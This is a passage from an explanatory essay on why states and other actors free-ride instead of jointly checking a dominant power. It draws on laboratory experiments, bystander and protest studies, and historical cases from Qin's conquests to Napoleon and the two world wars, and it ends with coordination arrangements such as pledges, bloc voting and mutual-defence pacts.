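| Same for a random time | 87.9 | 53.2 | 9.5 | 26.9 |

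In the first ten rounds, when leaders exploited both players, the two resisted together 69 per cent of the time. Leaders soon learned to treat the players differently, and after those rounds more than 95 per cent of exploitation targeted only one player. This is good evidence for the central claim of Weingast's model, that unequal treatment protects a ruler from joint resistance.

The model predicts the favoured player's behaviour less well. When partners change every round, a favoured player who cares only about money should never resist, but joint resistance did occur occasionally. Cason and Mui infer that some people will accept a loss to oppose a leader who exploits someone else.

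Messages helped players who were willing to resist find each other. When both players announced that they would resist, they did so together between 48 and 70 per cent of the time, depending on the version of the game. When only the victim announced it, they resisted together less than 4 per cent of the time. Victims have an obvious reason to want resistance, so other players learn little from their announcements. Victims learned more when a favoured player announced resistance, and they acted on it.

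Repeated play, which Weingast expected to protect the groups, also gave leaders time to retaliate. In 22 games of the eight-round version, the leader exploited only one player in the first round, the favoured player resisted, and exploitation later became the norm. In 18 of them, the leader turned on the favoured player who had resisted. To test whether fear of retaliation held people back, Cason and Mui ran a version that shuffled the two players' labels every round, so the leader could not tell who had resisted. Resistance by favoured players rose from 13 to 30 per cent, and joint resistance from 8 to 25 per cent, without any messages.

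A checker that profits from the dominant actor's favour may thus stay out because it fears becoming the next victim, as well as to keep its gains. States can rarely hide a military challenge, but the finding may matter for anonymous complaints by a monopolist's customers or secret ballots in an international body.

Committees may reason more coldly than individuals, so findings about individuals may not apply to organisations. In a further experiment, Cason and Mui replaced each player in the repeated game with a group that had to decide together. Leaders' groups exploited others as often as individual leaders had, resistance was equally common, and messages could again help. This makes the results somewhat more credible for governments and firms, although the groups were small, made up of students in a laboratory, and did not answer to voters or shareholders.

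Results also varied widely around the averages. When participants could send messages and kept the same partners for 50 rounds, the share of rounds with exploitation ranged from 10 per cent in one session to 94 per cent in another. Once a pair has established whether it will resist, the pattern seems to persist. The averages therefore don't reliably predict what any one group of states will do, even if the direction of the effects holds.

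### Buying off customers one by one

Experiments on exclusive contracts test the related idea that a dominant seller can pay some customers to give up a competitor that all of them would prefer. *Naked exclusion in the lab* describes an experiment in which 198 students in Copenhagen played 20 rounds as a seller or as one of two buyers. Each buyer earned 500 points if both refused the seller's contract. If either signed, each earned 165, plus any payment for signing. The seller earned 50 if both refused, and 500 minus its payments if either signed.

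Fully compensating one buyer took 335, which the seller could afford, and compensating both would have taken 670. A seller that had to make equal offers therefore depended on the buyers failing to coordinate, while a seller that could make different offers needed to satisfy only one buyer. A seller that approached the buyers in turn should have been able to exclude the competitor for a payment of 0 or 1, but in practice such sellers had to pay much more.

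The ability to make different offers to different buyers mattered mainly when buyers could communicate. According to *Naked exclusion in the lab*, Landeo and Spier found that when buyers could not communicate, sellers with this ability did not exclude the competitor more often than sellers without it. Such buyers often failed to coordinate anyway, so the seller did not need to divide them. When buyers could communicate, sellers who had to treat them equally made more generous offers, while sellers who did not have to tended to favour one buyer over the other.

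A dominant actor's separate deals may therefore be a sign that its rivals are communicating well, so such deals are not evidence that communication is useless.

Landeo and Spier found that exclusion was more common when a participant in the role of seller chose the offers than when the researchers fixed the buyers' payoffs in advance. In *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure* (2012), they added a participant who played the potential competitor. The buyers coordinated better on letting the competitor into the market when it could communicate with them. An outsider that would gain from a successful challenge may thus help the checkers to organise one, even if it can't take part.

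The evidence on secrecy is mixed. In an earlier version of Landeo and Spier's paper, secret offers reduced the seller's power to exclude profitably. *Naked exclusion in the lab* reports that exclusion was not significantly more or less frequent when buyers could not see each other's offers.

These experiments resemble dealings between organisations more closely than the volunteering experiments do, because participants acted as parties to a commercial contract and could reject offers they thought too low. Large firms may be less likely than students to refuse a small payment out of spite, so a real seller might pay less. The seller's task is also easiest in the two-buyer version, where one signature is enough. *Naked exclusion in the lab* cites a 2010 experiment by Angela Smith in which exclusion became less likely when the seller needed more signatures. This supports the prediction that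 a dominant actor has more difficulty when it must win over more of its rivals.

### Bystanders and protesters

Outside the laboratory, people can usually see one another and may face physical danger. Psychologists have studied emergencies since the 1960s and found that a person is less likely to help when more bystanders are present. The best-known experiment, by John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968), could not show whether victims were worse off in larger groups, because, as Kopányi-Peuker points out, each group contained only one real subject and the others were the researchers' assistants.

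For *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), Richard Philpot and colleagues examined surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and South Africa. In about nine out of ten, at least one bystander did something to help, and usually several did. Someone was more likely to intervene when more bystanders were present.

This contradicts the prediction that larger groups are more likely to do nothing, but fits several of the models that predict the opposite. A larger crowd is more likely to include somebody with little to lose by intervening, and each person who steps in may make it safer for the next. The footage does not distinguish between these explanations. The researchers also did not assign people to crowds at random, so busy places may differ from quiet ones in other ways that affect intervention.

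The comparison with states is limited because many of the bystanders' actions, such as calming gestures or standing between the opponents, took fairly little effort. A person could also try one and withdraw if it went badly, whereas a government that sends troops against a stronger neighbour cannot withdraw so easily. Diplomatic protests and small sanctions are closer to what the bystanders did, so the footage gives some reason to expect that a larger group of states will produce at least one response of this kind.

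Protest is a better test of whether people free-ride on others' courage. Davide Cantoni, David Yang, Noam Yuchtman and Jane Zhang studied it in *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019). Before an anti-authoritarian march in Hong Kong on 1 July 2016, they asked university students whether they planned to go and how many others they expected to go. The day before the march, they told a random subset of them how many of their fellow students planned to go. Afterwards they asked all the students whether they had gone.

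Students became less likely to attend a protest when they learned that more people planned to go than they had thought, and more likely when they learned that fewer did. Many theories of protest assume the opposite, because a larger crowd protects its members and is more likely to succeed. Students were chosen at random to receive the information, so the result is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the correlation between confidence and volunteering among the online workers.

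These students' behavior partly resembled that of a checker in the threshold game who already expects enough partners. But one student makes practically no difference to a march of thousands, so concern about being pivotal can hardly explain their choice, unless they greatly overestimated their own influence. They may instead have felt less obliged to go once they knew the cause had enough supporters, or seen less value in showing commitment when many others would show it too.

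Among three or four states, one state's choice often decides the outcome, so a government has a much stronger reason than a student had to adjust to what others do. As in the threshold game, though, news that one ally will fight may either bring in a second or keep it out, depending on how many are needed. The students were also deciding about a single day at an annual march. If they had expected the authorities to use force, the safety of a large crowd might have mattered more to them than the chance to stay at home.

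## How often have states combined against the strongest?

Governments facing a conqueror have far more at stake than a student deciding whether to join a march, and balance-of-power theory predicts that they will usually resist. In Waltz's version, no higher authority protects states, so those that want to survive arm or ally against any state that threatens to become too strong. Even if each state cares only about its own safety, their combined efforts stop any one state from dominating the rest.

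Free-riding is a reason to doubt this prediction, but scholars disagree about how often states have failed to resist. Fiammenghi, in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, traces part of the disagreement to an ambiguity in Waltz's book. "Balancing" can refer to what individual states do or to what happens to the system as a whole. Suppose state B is growing stronger, and A arms heavily enough to match it while C, D and E do nothing. The theory is then wrong about the behaviour of three states out of four but right about the outcome. The three idle states may well have been free-riding on A, as in a volunteer's dilemma where somebody volunteers. If all four states instead resist B and lose, the theory is right about their behaviour but wrong about the outcome.

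### Counting coalitions

The best evidence that states do combine against the strongest comes from Europe. In a 2005 article covering 1495 to 1999, the political scientists Jack Levy and William Thompson compared the leading land power's share of the great powers' military strength with the alliances other great powers formed against it. They found that an opposing coalition was likely once the leader held about a third of the total, but found no general tendency to combine against weaker leaders. At one third, a leader is dangerous to each of its neighbours but still weaker than all of them together, so challenging it is worthwhile and feasible.

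Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, found that over the past five centuries coalitions against the leading sea power were much rarer than coalitions against a dominant power in Europe. When power in the global system was more concentrated, opposing coalitions were fewer and smaller, and states allied with the leading sea power more often than against it. Their explanation is that sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory.

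If they are right, free-riding explains little of this. A great power that loses little from another's naval supremacy has no reason to want anyone to challenge it. But the explanation applies only to relations among great powers. Britain used its naval supremacy to conquer large parts of Asia and Africa, and the people who lived there had good reason to want someone to stop it.

Fiammenghi proposes a different reason why states might not resist a very strong leader. He argues that a state at first becomes safer as it grows, because it can attract allies and deter rivals. Further growth makes it less safe, as allies desert it and opponents mobilise. If it grows so strong that no coalition could defeat it, the others give up and side with it, and it becomes safer again. If few coalitions form against a leading power, it could therefore be because other states do not fear it or because they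 consider resistance hopeless.

Balance-of-power theory does much worse outside modern Europe. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (William Wohlforth, Richard Little, Stuart Kaufman and colleagues, 2007) presents eight case studies spanning more than 2,000 years, including Assyria, Rome and ancient China, and finds no general tendency towards balance. Free-riding was one obstacle to resistance. Threatened states were also often unsure which neighbour was the real danger, and many were slow to copy the methods that had made the leader strong. When a leader failed to dominate, it was often because it could not govern what it had conquered or because new powers from outside the region had entered the contest.

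These studies measure different things, so their findings conflict less than they appear to. Levy and Thompson count alliances, so a coalition that forms and then loses supports the theory. Wohlforth and colleagues ask whether one state came to dominate, so the same coalition counts against it. The findings also depend on the region studied. No state has ever conquered all of Europe's great powers, so a study confined to Europe leaves out the most complete failures.

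Neither counting coalitions nor studying outcomes isolates the effect of free-riding. A count misses cases in which a strong state held back because it expected a coalition to form. In a study of outcomes, a balance that resulted from the leader's administrative weakness may look like the result of resistance. Individual cases can be more informative, because the records sometimes show why a state stayed out.

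### Qin's conquest of its rivals

Between 230 and 221 BC, the state of Qin conquered its six main rivals, Han, Zhao, Wei, Chu, Yan and Qi, and founded the first Chinese empire. The rivals had understood the danger for about a century. Their diplomats called an alliance against Qin "vertical" because most of its potential members lay along a north-south line. Qin responded with "horizontal" alliances, which were separate agreements with individual rivals. The table lists the main joint campaigns against Qin.

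| Date (BC) | Attackers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 318 | Wei, Zhao, Han, Yan and Chu | Qin defeated them |
| 298–296 | Qi, Wei and Han | They broke through Qin's main defensive pass, and Qin gave back some land |
| 287 | Five states under Zhao's leadership | They stopped before a major battle, and Qin gave back some land |
| 247 | Wei, Zhao, Han, Chu and Yan | They defeated a Qin army, then dispersed |
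| 241 | Zhao, Chu, Wei, Han and Yan | They retreated when Qin counter-attacked |

Qin's rivals struggled to stay together. Weakness alone cannot explain their failure, since three of them together forced concessions from Qin in 296 BC. Victoria Tin-bor Hui, in *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe* (2005), attributes Qin's success partly to reforms that let it conscript and tax its population directly, and partly to its skill at dividing opponents that were also trying to take land from one another.

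In 313 BC, according to the traditional histories, a Qin envoy offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is a few hundred metres) if he broke his alliance with Qi. After the king did so, the envoy claimed to have promised only six. Chu attacked Qin in anger, without Qi's help, and lost. Qin later adopted a policy of befriending distant states while attacking nearby ones, which gave the distant states reason to hope it would spare them.

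Qin's rivals also combined against Qi, one of their own. In 286 BC, Qi annexed a smaller neighbour, Song, and for a time looked at least as dangerous as Qin. Two years later, Yan, Zhao, Wei and Han joined Qin in a war that crippled Qi. This alliance was balancing as the theory describes it, but it removed the rival best able to resist Qin.

The clearest example of free-riding came in 260 BC, when Qin was fighting Zhao in the largest war of the period. Zhao was running out of food and asked Qi for grain. An adviser to the king of Qi argued that Zhao shielded Qi as the lips shield the teeth, and that Qin would attack Qi after defeating Zhao. The king refused to help. Qi was furthest from Qin and would have benefited if Zhao had held out without Qi's help. Zhao lost the battle and most of its army. When Qin besieged Zhao's capital soon afterwards, Wei and Chu came to the rescue, but Qi still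 stayed out.

Qin also bribed its rivals' ministers. The historian Sima Qian, writing about a century after the conquest, records that an adviser told the king of Qin in 237 BC that 300,000 pieces of gold would be enough to ruin the other states' plans. The chief minister of Qi took Qin's money and advised against helping the other states or preparing for war, and in 221 BC Qi surrendered almost without a fight. Bribing ministers may be cheaper than compensating their states, because a minister can settle for far less than his country stands to lose.

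These accounts call for some caution because later writers shaped them into lessons about foolish kings and clever advisers, and some of the speeches are probably invented. The order of conquest and which states joined the coalitions are better established, and these facts are enough to show that Qi stayed out of the last two campaigns while the states between it and Qin were fighting for survival.

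### Seven coalitions against France

The wars of 1792 to 1815 began much like the wars against Qin, but ended in France's defeat. After its revolution, France conscripted soldiers on a scale no other European state then matched, and Hui compares its bid for dominance with Qin's. France's opponents formed seven coalitions, the first two mainly before Napoleon took power.

| Years | Main opponents of France | Major powers that stayed out or left early | Result |
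|---|---|---|---|
| 1792–97 | Austria, Prussia, Britain, Spain | Prussia and Spain left in 1795 | Austria made peace |
| 1798–1802 | Austria, Russia, Britain | Prussia stayed out, and Russia withdrew after 1799 | Austria and then Britain made peace |
| 1805 | Austria, Russia, Britain | Prussia | France won at Austerlitz |
| 1806–07 | Prussia, Russia, Britain | Austria | France won at Jena and Friedland |
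| 1809 | Austria, Britain | Prussia and Russia | France won at Wagram |
| 1813–14 | Russia, Prussia, Austria, Britain | None | Napoleon abdicated |
| 1815 | Russia, Prussia, Austria, Britain | None | Napoleon lost at Waterloo |

In each of the five coalitions that lost, at least one of Austria, Prussia and Russia stayed out or left early. In a 1996 article on the same wars, Richard Rosecrance and Chih-Cheng Lo considered them a puzzle for balance-of-power theory because so many states stood aside or joined Napoleon. If we only counted alliances, these years would look like strong support for the theory, because some great power was nearly always fighting France.

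Prussia's conduct in 1805 shows how hard it is to name a single motive. It agreed with Russia to offer Napoleon terms, and to join the war if he refused them. Until the fighting was decided, it could hope that others would stop Napoleon without it. Its envoy was still waiting to deliver the terms when Napoleon defeated Austria and Russia at Austerlitz. Prussia then took a reward from the winner, accepting Hanover, a German territory that belonged to the British king, in return for an alliance with France. The following year Napoleon discussed giving Hanover back to Britain, and Prussia went to war before Russian troops could reach it. Napoleon destroyed its army within weeks.

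By 1813 Napoleon had lost most of an army of more than half a million men in Russia, so challenging him was less dangerous. Prussia and Austria had also learned that a separate peace gave them little protection. Austria still waited until August to join the war, after Napoleon had beaten the Russians and Prussians twice that spring. Those defeats suggested that two continental powers were not enough to defeat him but three might be, so Austria had reason to think its entry could decide the war.

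The allies then agreed not to make peace separately, and each promised to keep 150,000 men in the field. But they finally united just after France's losses in Russia, so we cannot tell from this case how much of their success came from overcoming free-riding and how much from facing a weaker France.

### Two responses to Germany

Germany twice threatened to dominate Europe in the twentieth century, and the other powers responded in opposite ways. In 1914, France and Russia went to war at once and at full strength. In the late 1930s, the threatened powers tried to leave the burden to one another. Waltz's theory allows for both chain-ganging, the mistake of recklessly following allies into war, and buck-passing, the mistake of leaving others to confront the threat. Christensen and Snyder object that a theory compatible with opposite policies can't explain why states choose either one. To distinguish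 the two cases, they add leaders' beliefs about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in war.

An adapted version of the three-checker game shows how this works. Suppose Germany attacks B, and A must decide whether to join in. As before, A gains 10 if the attacker fails and loses 4 by fighting. If A and B fight together, they are sure to win. If B fights alone, it holds out with probability p. Joining is therefore worth 6 to A and staying out is worth 10p, so A stays out if it thinks p is above 0.6. If A believes that attackers usually win quickly, it might put p at 0.2, which makes staying out worth only 2, so it joins. If it believes that defenders can hold out for years, it might put p at 0.9, which makes staying out worth 9, so it stays out.

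A's belief about defence is therefore a belief about whether its help would decide the outcome. The same figures explain chain-ganging. If A thinks B will probably fall without help, it will join even a war that B started recklessly. B knows this, so A cannot restrain B by threatening to stay out. Christensen and Snyder's second motive for buck-passing, the hope that others will exhaust themselves, makes A more reluctant to join. If a long war between B and Germany is worth a further 2 to A because it weakens both, A stays out whenever it thinks B has a better than even chance of surviving without help.

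Before 1914, most governments thought attackers had the advantage, and Russia's change of policy is the best evidence that this belief mattered. As late as 1910, the Russian General Staff expected Germany to attack Russia first if war began over the Balkans, yet it resisted French requests for an early joint offensive. From about 1911, it increasingly expected Germany to attack France first, which gave Russia an obvious chance to wait. Instead, Russia committed to attacking early, because the General Staff had also come to believe that Germany might defeat France in weeks and then turn east with its whole army. This is the reverse of what we would expect if states simply resisted when they were next in line and passed the buck when they were not.

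Russia kept its commitment in August 1914. It invaded East Prussia before its army had fully mobilised, and at Tannenberg the Germans encircled and destroyed a force of 100,000 men. But Germany moved two army corps east, which may have slightly relieved the French at the Marne. France had been equally eager to support Russia. In 1912 its leader Raymond Poincaré told the Russian ambassador that France would fight if Russia did, and some French officials hoped a war would start in the Balkans, because Russia would then be certain to take part.

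Britain behaved differently, as the theory would predict, because the Channel protected it from a quick defeat. Britain planned to send only about four divisions at first, relied on a naval blockade and expected France and Russia to do most of the fighting on land. Some ministers wanted to finish the war with the strongest army of any country. Britain changed its strategy decisively only in 1916, when French resources and morale were nearly exhausted.

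By the 1930s, leaders who remembered the trenches assumed that any attack would be slow and bloody. Stalin had said in 1925 that if war came, the Soviet Union should be the last to act, so that it could decide the outcome. During the Munich crisis of 1938, he offered to help Czechoslovakia if France did too. France would have had to do most of the fighting, because the Soviet Union had no border with Germany. In March 1939, Stalin said that the democracies were stronger than Germany and that the Soviet Union would not take risks for other countries' benefit. He was astonished when France collapsed in 1940, and asked his colleagues, "Couldn't they put up any resistance at all?"

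Christensen and Snyder consider other explanations for the difference between the two wars. Ideological distrust between France and the Soviet Union does not seem sufficient, because republican France and autocratic Russia had formed a close alliance before 1914. The new states of Eastern Europe separated the Soviet Union from Germany, but Stalin continued to pass the buck after the two countries divided Poland and shared a border. Horror at the casualties of the First World War might explain British and French caution, but it hardly explains Stalin's.

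The comparison covers only two wars, and leaders' beliefs about warfare are hard to measure. But here the beliefs appear in planning papers and private conversations, so Christensen and Snyder do not have to infer them from the policies they want to explain. Both sets of beliefs were largely wrong, since defenders had the advantage in 1914 and attackers had a much better chance by 1940. Christensen and Snyder suggest that leaders had learned too much from the previous war, and that the armed forces, which tend to prefer attacking, had more influence over policy in 1914.

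### Delay as a rival explanation

The evidence of free-riding is weaker for Britain and France than for Stalin. Both hoped to pass part of the burden to others. When Germany sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, breaking the treaties that kept the region demilitarised, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was an occasion for Britain to take the lead. But France and Britain eventually guaranteed Poland's independence, and they declared war in 1939 without waiting for Germany to attack them.

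Savic and Shirkey argue in *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security* that the two governments were mainly passing the burden to the future. They were rearming and hoped to confront Germany more successfully in 1940 than they could have in 1936 or 1938. In Savic and Shirkey's formal model, a threatened state can act now, leave the task to another state, or wait, and waiting is the stronger temptation.

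A state might delay even if it had nobody to free-ride on. If stopping a dominant state now would be worth 10 to a state acting alone and cost it 6, the net gain would be 4. In two years, success would be worth only 8 because some of the damage would be done, but rearming could reduce the cost to 3, so waiting would bring a net gain of 5. Uncertainty can also favor delay. If there is only an even chance that the dominant state is hostile, stopping it is worth nothing if it isn't, and two years will reveal the answer, then acting now has an expected payoff of −1 and waiting has one of 2.5.

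The danger in waiting is that the other state is arming too. If the cost in two years turned out to be 7 instead of 3, a checker that knew it faced a hostile state would have cut its net gain from 4 to 1 by waiting. This helps explain another of Savic and Shirkey's conclusions, that uncertainty about a rising state's capabilities causes more trouble than uncertainty about its intentions. A government that knows its rival's strength can work out how large an army it would need if the rival proved hostile, but a government that knows only that its rival is hostile can't judge how much to arm or whether time is on its side. In their account, Britain and France were largely convinced that Hitler wanted to overturn the existing order but were unsure how far he had built up his forces.

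Whether the delay helped is still debatable. Britain used the time to build modern fighters and a radar network. Germany took over Czechoslovakia, which had 34 divisions and one of Europe's largest arms industries. Germany could then attack its opponents separately, as Qin had done.

Savic and Shirkey also argue that a threatened state and a rising one do not strike a bargain to avoid the expense of an arms race because the rising state cannot make a believable promise not to use its new strength later. They conclude that all balancing results from this commitment problem. A state that could make that promise believable would therefore face less resistance, however strong it became. This may be another reason for the lack of coalitions against leading sea powers, if other great powers thought that a navy posed little threat to their territory.

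Delay and free-riding are compatible, and some of the evidence fits both. Savic and Shirkey themselves report that doubts about whether third parties would help were among the reasons for appeasement. Britain was free-riding if it waited because it thought France could hold Germany back alone, but if it waited because it could not rely on France, the problem was a coordination failure. Stalin also had a reason to delay, since he expected his army to be stronger relative to Germany's within two or three years. But his surprise at France's quick defeat in 1940 indicates that he had been counting on the French to fight for a long time.

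### How much does another ally add?

If states free-ride inside a coalition as well as before it forms, its real strength is less than the sum of its members' strengths. In the earlier example of total effort with rising marginal cost, a second checker raised the chance of success from 50 to only 58 per cent. The chance would have risen to 63 per cent if the first checker had not reduced its effort.

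*The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* (*Journal of Politics*, 2025) estimates such effects from data on how international disputes escalated and ended. Its model covers both the bargaining before a war and the fighting, and allows for free-riding and competition between partners. It finds that the effectiveness of a country's military effort depends most on its population and economy, and less on its type of government and geopolitical situation.

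The study also uses the model to simulate how much the two world wars would have changed if the United States had joined sooner. Adding American forces to those that Britain, France and Russia actually fielded would overstate the benefit, so the simulation allows for the possibility that these allies would have relied on the United States and fought less hard themselves.

The reliability of such a simulation depends on its assumptions about how allies respond to one another. Kenkel and Ramsay (2016) describe the general method in *A Quantitative Bargaining Theory of War*. Each state in their model chooses its own level of effort, and they assume that the historical data result from equilibrium behaviour. The method can therefore estimate how much free-riding would matter if states reasoned in this way, but it provides weaker evidence that states do reason in this way. The leaders of 1914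 and 1939 may have been far from equilibrium because they held mistaken beliefs about attack and defence.

A strong partner may also deter an attack while encouraging the others to do less. *Collective Deterrence* (Wolford, Landry and Galambos 2026) models a great power and any number of partners that defend the existing order against one challenger. Each defender knows only its own cost of war. In the model, when the great power gains more from fighting, its partners free-ride more, but the challenger is less likely to attack. Adding partners can strengthen or weaken deterrence, depending on how far the great power dominates the coalition. A large gap in spending between allies therefore does not by itself mean that their alliance is failing.

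### Telling free-riding from other reasons

To show that a state was free-riding, historians need evidence that it wanted the challenge to succeed, could have helped, and held back because it expected others to do enough. They can rarely observe all three directly, but each possible motive for holding back implies that something different would have led the state to join.

| Reason for staying out | What would probably change the state's mind | Possible example |
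|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | Learning that others will do less | The Soviet Union in 1939 |
| Weakness | More partners or outside help | Small states near Germany in the 1930s |
| Misjudgement of the threat | Better information about who is dangerous | The states that attacked Qi in 284 BC |
| Lack of interest | A threat to something it values | Great powers facing a leading sea power |
| Preparing to act later | Completing its rearmament, or learning that time favours its rival | Britain and France in 1938 |
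| A separate deal | Losing the reward, or ceasing to believe in it | Prussia after Austerlitz |

Weakness is the easiest motive to confuse with free-riding, because a weak state also has reason to say that others should go first. As with coordination failure, the difference shows in how the state responds when a strong partner offers to fight. Savic and Shirkey's study of smaller states suggests where to find genuine weakness. They expect a small state to be more likely to bandwagon, or join the stronger side, if it is cut off from potential allies, depends heavily on the rising power for trade, and belongs to no effective international organisation with the others. Many of Germany's eastern neighbours were in that position in the 1930s. Even a small state in that position may join the stronger side for gain, which Schweller calls "bandwagoning for profit".

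Several motives can also operate at once. Stalin was free-riding on France, and this looked safe to him because he overestimated its strength. Christensen and Snyder think that if he had known how quickly France would fall, he would probably have attacked Germany while it was fighting France, as Russia did in 1914. If they are right, correct information would have ended the free-riding even though his aims stayed the same.

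The most convincing evidence of free-riding comes from a state that changes its effort when its partners' strength changes. In the First World War, for example, Britain limited its contribution while France and Russia seemed able to contain Germany, and greatly increased it in 1916 when they no longer did. If Britain had held back because it was weak, it would have had less reason to fight as its allies weakened, and if it had no interest in the outcome, it would have had no reason to fight at all. Qi faced a similar decision when Zhao ran short of grain, but still refused to help. Its king may have been free-riding with misplaced confidence, or he may have trusted Qin to keep its side of a friendly arrangement, and the surviving accounts do not settle which.

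## Which arrangements make checkers more likely to act?

Qi might have sent grain to Zhao if the two states had agreed beforehand on who had to help and what a state would lose by refusing. Such arrangements differ in which incentives they change, so a dominant actor can defeat them in different ways.

### Naming one responsible checker

When one challenger is enough, the three checkers can agree in advance that A will act. Like drawing lots, this needs no enforcement as long as A is sure that B and C will stay out.

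Under the agreement, B and C may rely on A even when they shouldn't. Suppose a crisis at home, for example, could stop A from acting, and the others would find out too late. B gets 10 if A acts, 0 if no one does, and 6 for certain if B itself challenges. B therefore leaves the task to A unless it thinks A is more than 40 per cent likely to fail. Without an agreement, there is only a 25 per cent chance that no one challenges. If A's risk of failing is between 25 and 40 per cent, B and C have no reason to abandon the agreement, even though it makes a challenge less likely.

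The dominant actor can also cause A to fail by secretly paying it. A payment of 6 is enough if everyone relies on A. When any of three checkers could stop the dominant actor, it has to pay all three, for a total of 18.

Naming B as a reserve, required to act if A has not done so by a certain date, can make A less likely to act. A may let the date pass on purpose, because it gets 10 if B challenges and only 6 if A does. To prevent this, the date must be late enough that the delay would harm A by more than the 4 it would gain by leaving the challenge to B.

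Checkers that face the same task many times can take turns, which spreads the burden and makes it harder for the dominant actor to target any one of them. In *The infinitely repeated volunteer's dilemma*, an experiment with pairs of players, turn-taking was the most common pattern when volunteering cost both players the same. When their costs differed, the player with the lower cost was more likely to volunteer.

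### Pledges that depend on enough others

If success takes several challengers, each needs some assurance that enough others will act. Battaglini and Palfrey give the example of a community event that needs three volunteers from a group of ten. Each person gains 0.5 if the event takes place. Each knows only their own cost of helping, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

The organiser could draw three names at random. Everyone would agree to this beforehand, since even a person with a cost of 1 has only a 30 per cent chance of having to bear it. But anyone with a cost above 0.5 would refuse once drawn.

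Battaglini and Palfrey therefore propose a "volunteer-based organisation". The organiser asks each person whether they are willing to help. If fewer than three say yes, the organiser cancels the event and nobody loses anything. Otherwise, the organiser picks three volunteers at random and tells them to help. Those three know the event will fail if any of them drops out. Since only people with costs below 0.5 volunteer, all three comply.

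Suppose costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Without an organiser, the only equilibrium in which everyone follows the same rule is that nobody helps, because the chance that one person's help will be decisive is always too low. With an organiser, people volunteer if their cost is below about 0.26, and the event takes place about half the time. A volunteer at that cutoff has a 30 per cent chance of bringing the number of volunteers up to three and a 58 per cent chance of having to help, whereas anyone who decided to help without an organiser would be certain to bear the cost.

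People can still free-ride by saying no at the start. About 95 per cent of the time, at least three of the ten have costs below 0.5 and would gain by jointly holding the event, but many of them say no, hoping that three others will say yes.

If every checker stood to gain more from a check than it would lose by carrying it out, none would refuse when drawn, and a simple lottery would always work. Checkers that each gain 10 and lose 4 are in this position, so they only need to agree on who will act.

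The organisation also helps much larger groups. In one of Battaglini and Palfrey's numerical examples, an organised group succeeds more than 20 per cent of the time even with over 10,000 members, while an unorganised group has no chance once it reaches 200. But as groups grow without limit, success depends on whether the threshold grows more slowly than n^(2/3), with or without an organisation. Battaglini and Palfrey prove that no organisation relying on voluntary compliance can do better. They conclude that a society of millions needs coercion, such as taxation, when a large share of its members must act.

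A hostile dominant actor can stop the challenge by bribing or frightening one participant, because the organiser calls on exactly as many people as it needs. A community event does not face this problem. The organiser can keep the other volunteers in reserve, but anyone who knows about the reserve may drop out and leave the job to them.

### Voting as a bloc

A coalition can also bind its members to a joint decision. Ball, Sarangi and Upadhyay (2025) tested this in *Coalitions Improve the Coordination and Provision of Public Goods* with 108 people, mostly undergraduates, in groups of six that changed every round. Each person had 10 units and either kept them all or contributed them all to a group project. Each contribution gave all six people 3 units each in some rounds and 7 in others.

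For the first eight rounds, each person decided alone whether to contribute. In the next twelve, people first chose whether to join a coalition, then learned how many had joined. The members then voted on whether to contribute, and the majority's decision bound them all, while outsiders decided for themselves. The last row of the table follows from the three above it.

| | Contribution pays each person 3 | Contribution pays each person 7 |
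|---|---|---|
| Contributed when everyone decided alone | 31% | 78% |
| Joined the coalition | 47% | 72% |
| Coalition members who contributed | 88% | 97% |
| Outsiders who contributed | 19% | 34% |
| All participants who contributed when coalitions were possible | 51% | 80% |

Coalition members contributed far more often than people who had decided alone, but this comparison exaggerates the effect because people more willing to contribute were also more likely to join. Overall, contributions rose considerably when the return was low and hardly at all when it was high. Only 12 per cent of those who turned out to be their coalition's sole member voted to contribute, compared with about 95 per cent in coalitions of six.

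Some of the increase may have other causes. In the second part, the researchers also tied each person's earnings partly to those of the worst-off member of the group, which gave many participants another reason to contribute. All participants also played the two parts in the same order.

The rules of the experiment made every vote binding. A government that loses a vote among its allies can still refuse to send troops.

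### Punishing those who stay out

When nobody can enforce a vote, checkers that face the same task repeatedly can threaten to punish a member that stays out. *On the repeated volunteer's dilemma with equal cost sharing* calculates how much the players must care about the future for such a threat to work. The threat is to end cooperation for good if anyone deviates from the agreed arrangement. A single volunteer needs no threat, since it would lose the benefit by withdrawing. Players must care most about the future when the arrangement has two volunteers, and less as the number of volunteers rises beyond two or as the group grows.

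A simplified example shows why a group of two volunteers is the hardest to hold together. Suppose the checkers must repeat a challenge every year at a total cost of 4, and if one withdraws, the others leave that checker to bear the whole cost in every later year. With two volunteers, each bears 2, so withdrawing saves 2 this year but adds 2 in every later year. Each stays if it values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. With three volunteers, each bears 1.33, so withdrawing saves only 1.33 and adds 2.67 in every later year. Each then stays if it values next year's payoff at least a third as much as this year's.

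The others have no reason to forgive the offender, because they benefit when the offender does all the work. The offender complies because it would rather lose 4 than 10. This works only if the offender can challenge the dominant actor alone.

The paper concludes that the best arrangement is for everyone to volunteer, partly because this treats all the players equally. Repeated interaction is less useful against a dominant actor that needs to win only once, because the checkers may have no later chance to punish those who didn't help. They must also be able to tell whether an absent member was unwilling or unable to help.

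### Mutual-defence commitments

Members of a mutual-defence pact promise to fight if the dominant actor attacks any of them. If the dominant actor believes them, it doesn't attack, and they don't have to fight. But it has reason to believe them only if each member would still prefer to keep its promise after another member is attacked.

In the earlier example, a dominant actor with a strength of 5 attacks C, one of three checkers with a strength of 2 each. If A thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of being the next target, saving C is worth 3 to it, less than the 4 it would lose by fighting. The pact changes A's decision only if A would lose more than 1 by breaking its promise, for instance because other states would be less willing to deal with it.

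Governments can make it harder for themselves to stay out. If A stations troops in C, an attack on C will probably kill some of them, and A's government may find it politically impossible not to respond. Loose treaty wording makes it easier to stay out. The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 treats an attack on one member as an attack on all, but it lets each take "such action as it deems necessary". A member could offer very little help without clearly breaking the treaty.

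It is also unclear who would punish a member that broke its promise. If A stays out and C falls, B could refuse to help A later, but A and B would be too weak to win together anyway, so this threat gives A no further reason to keep its promise.

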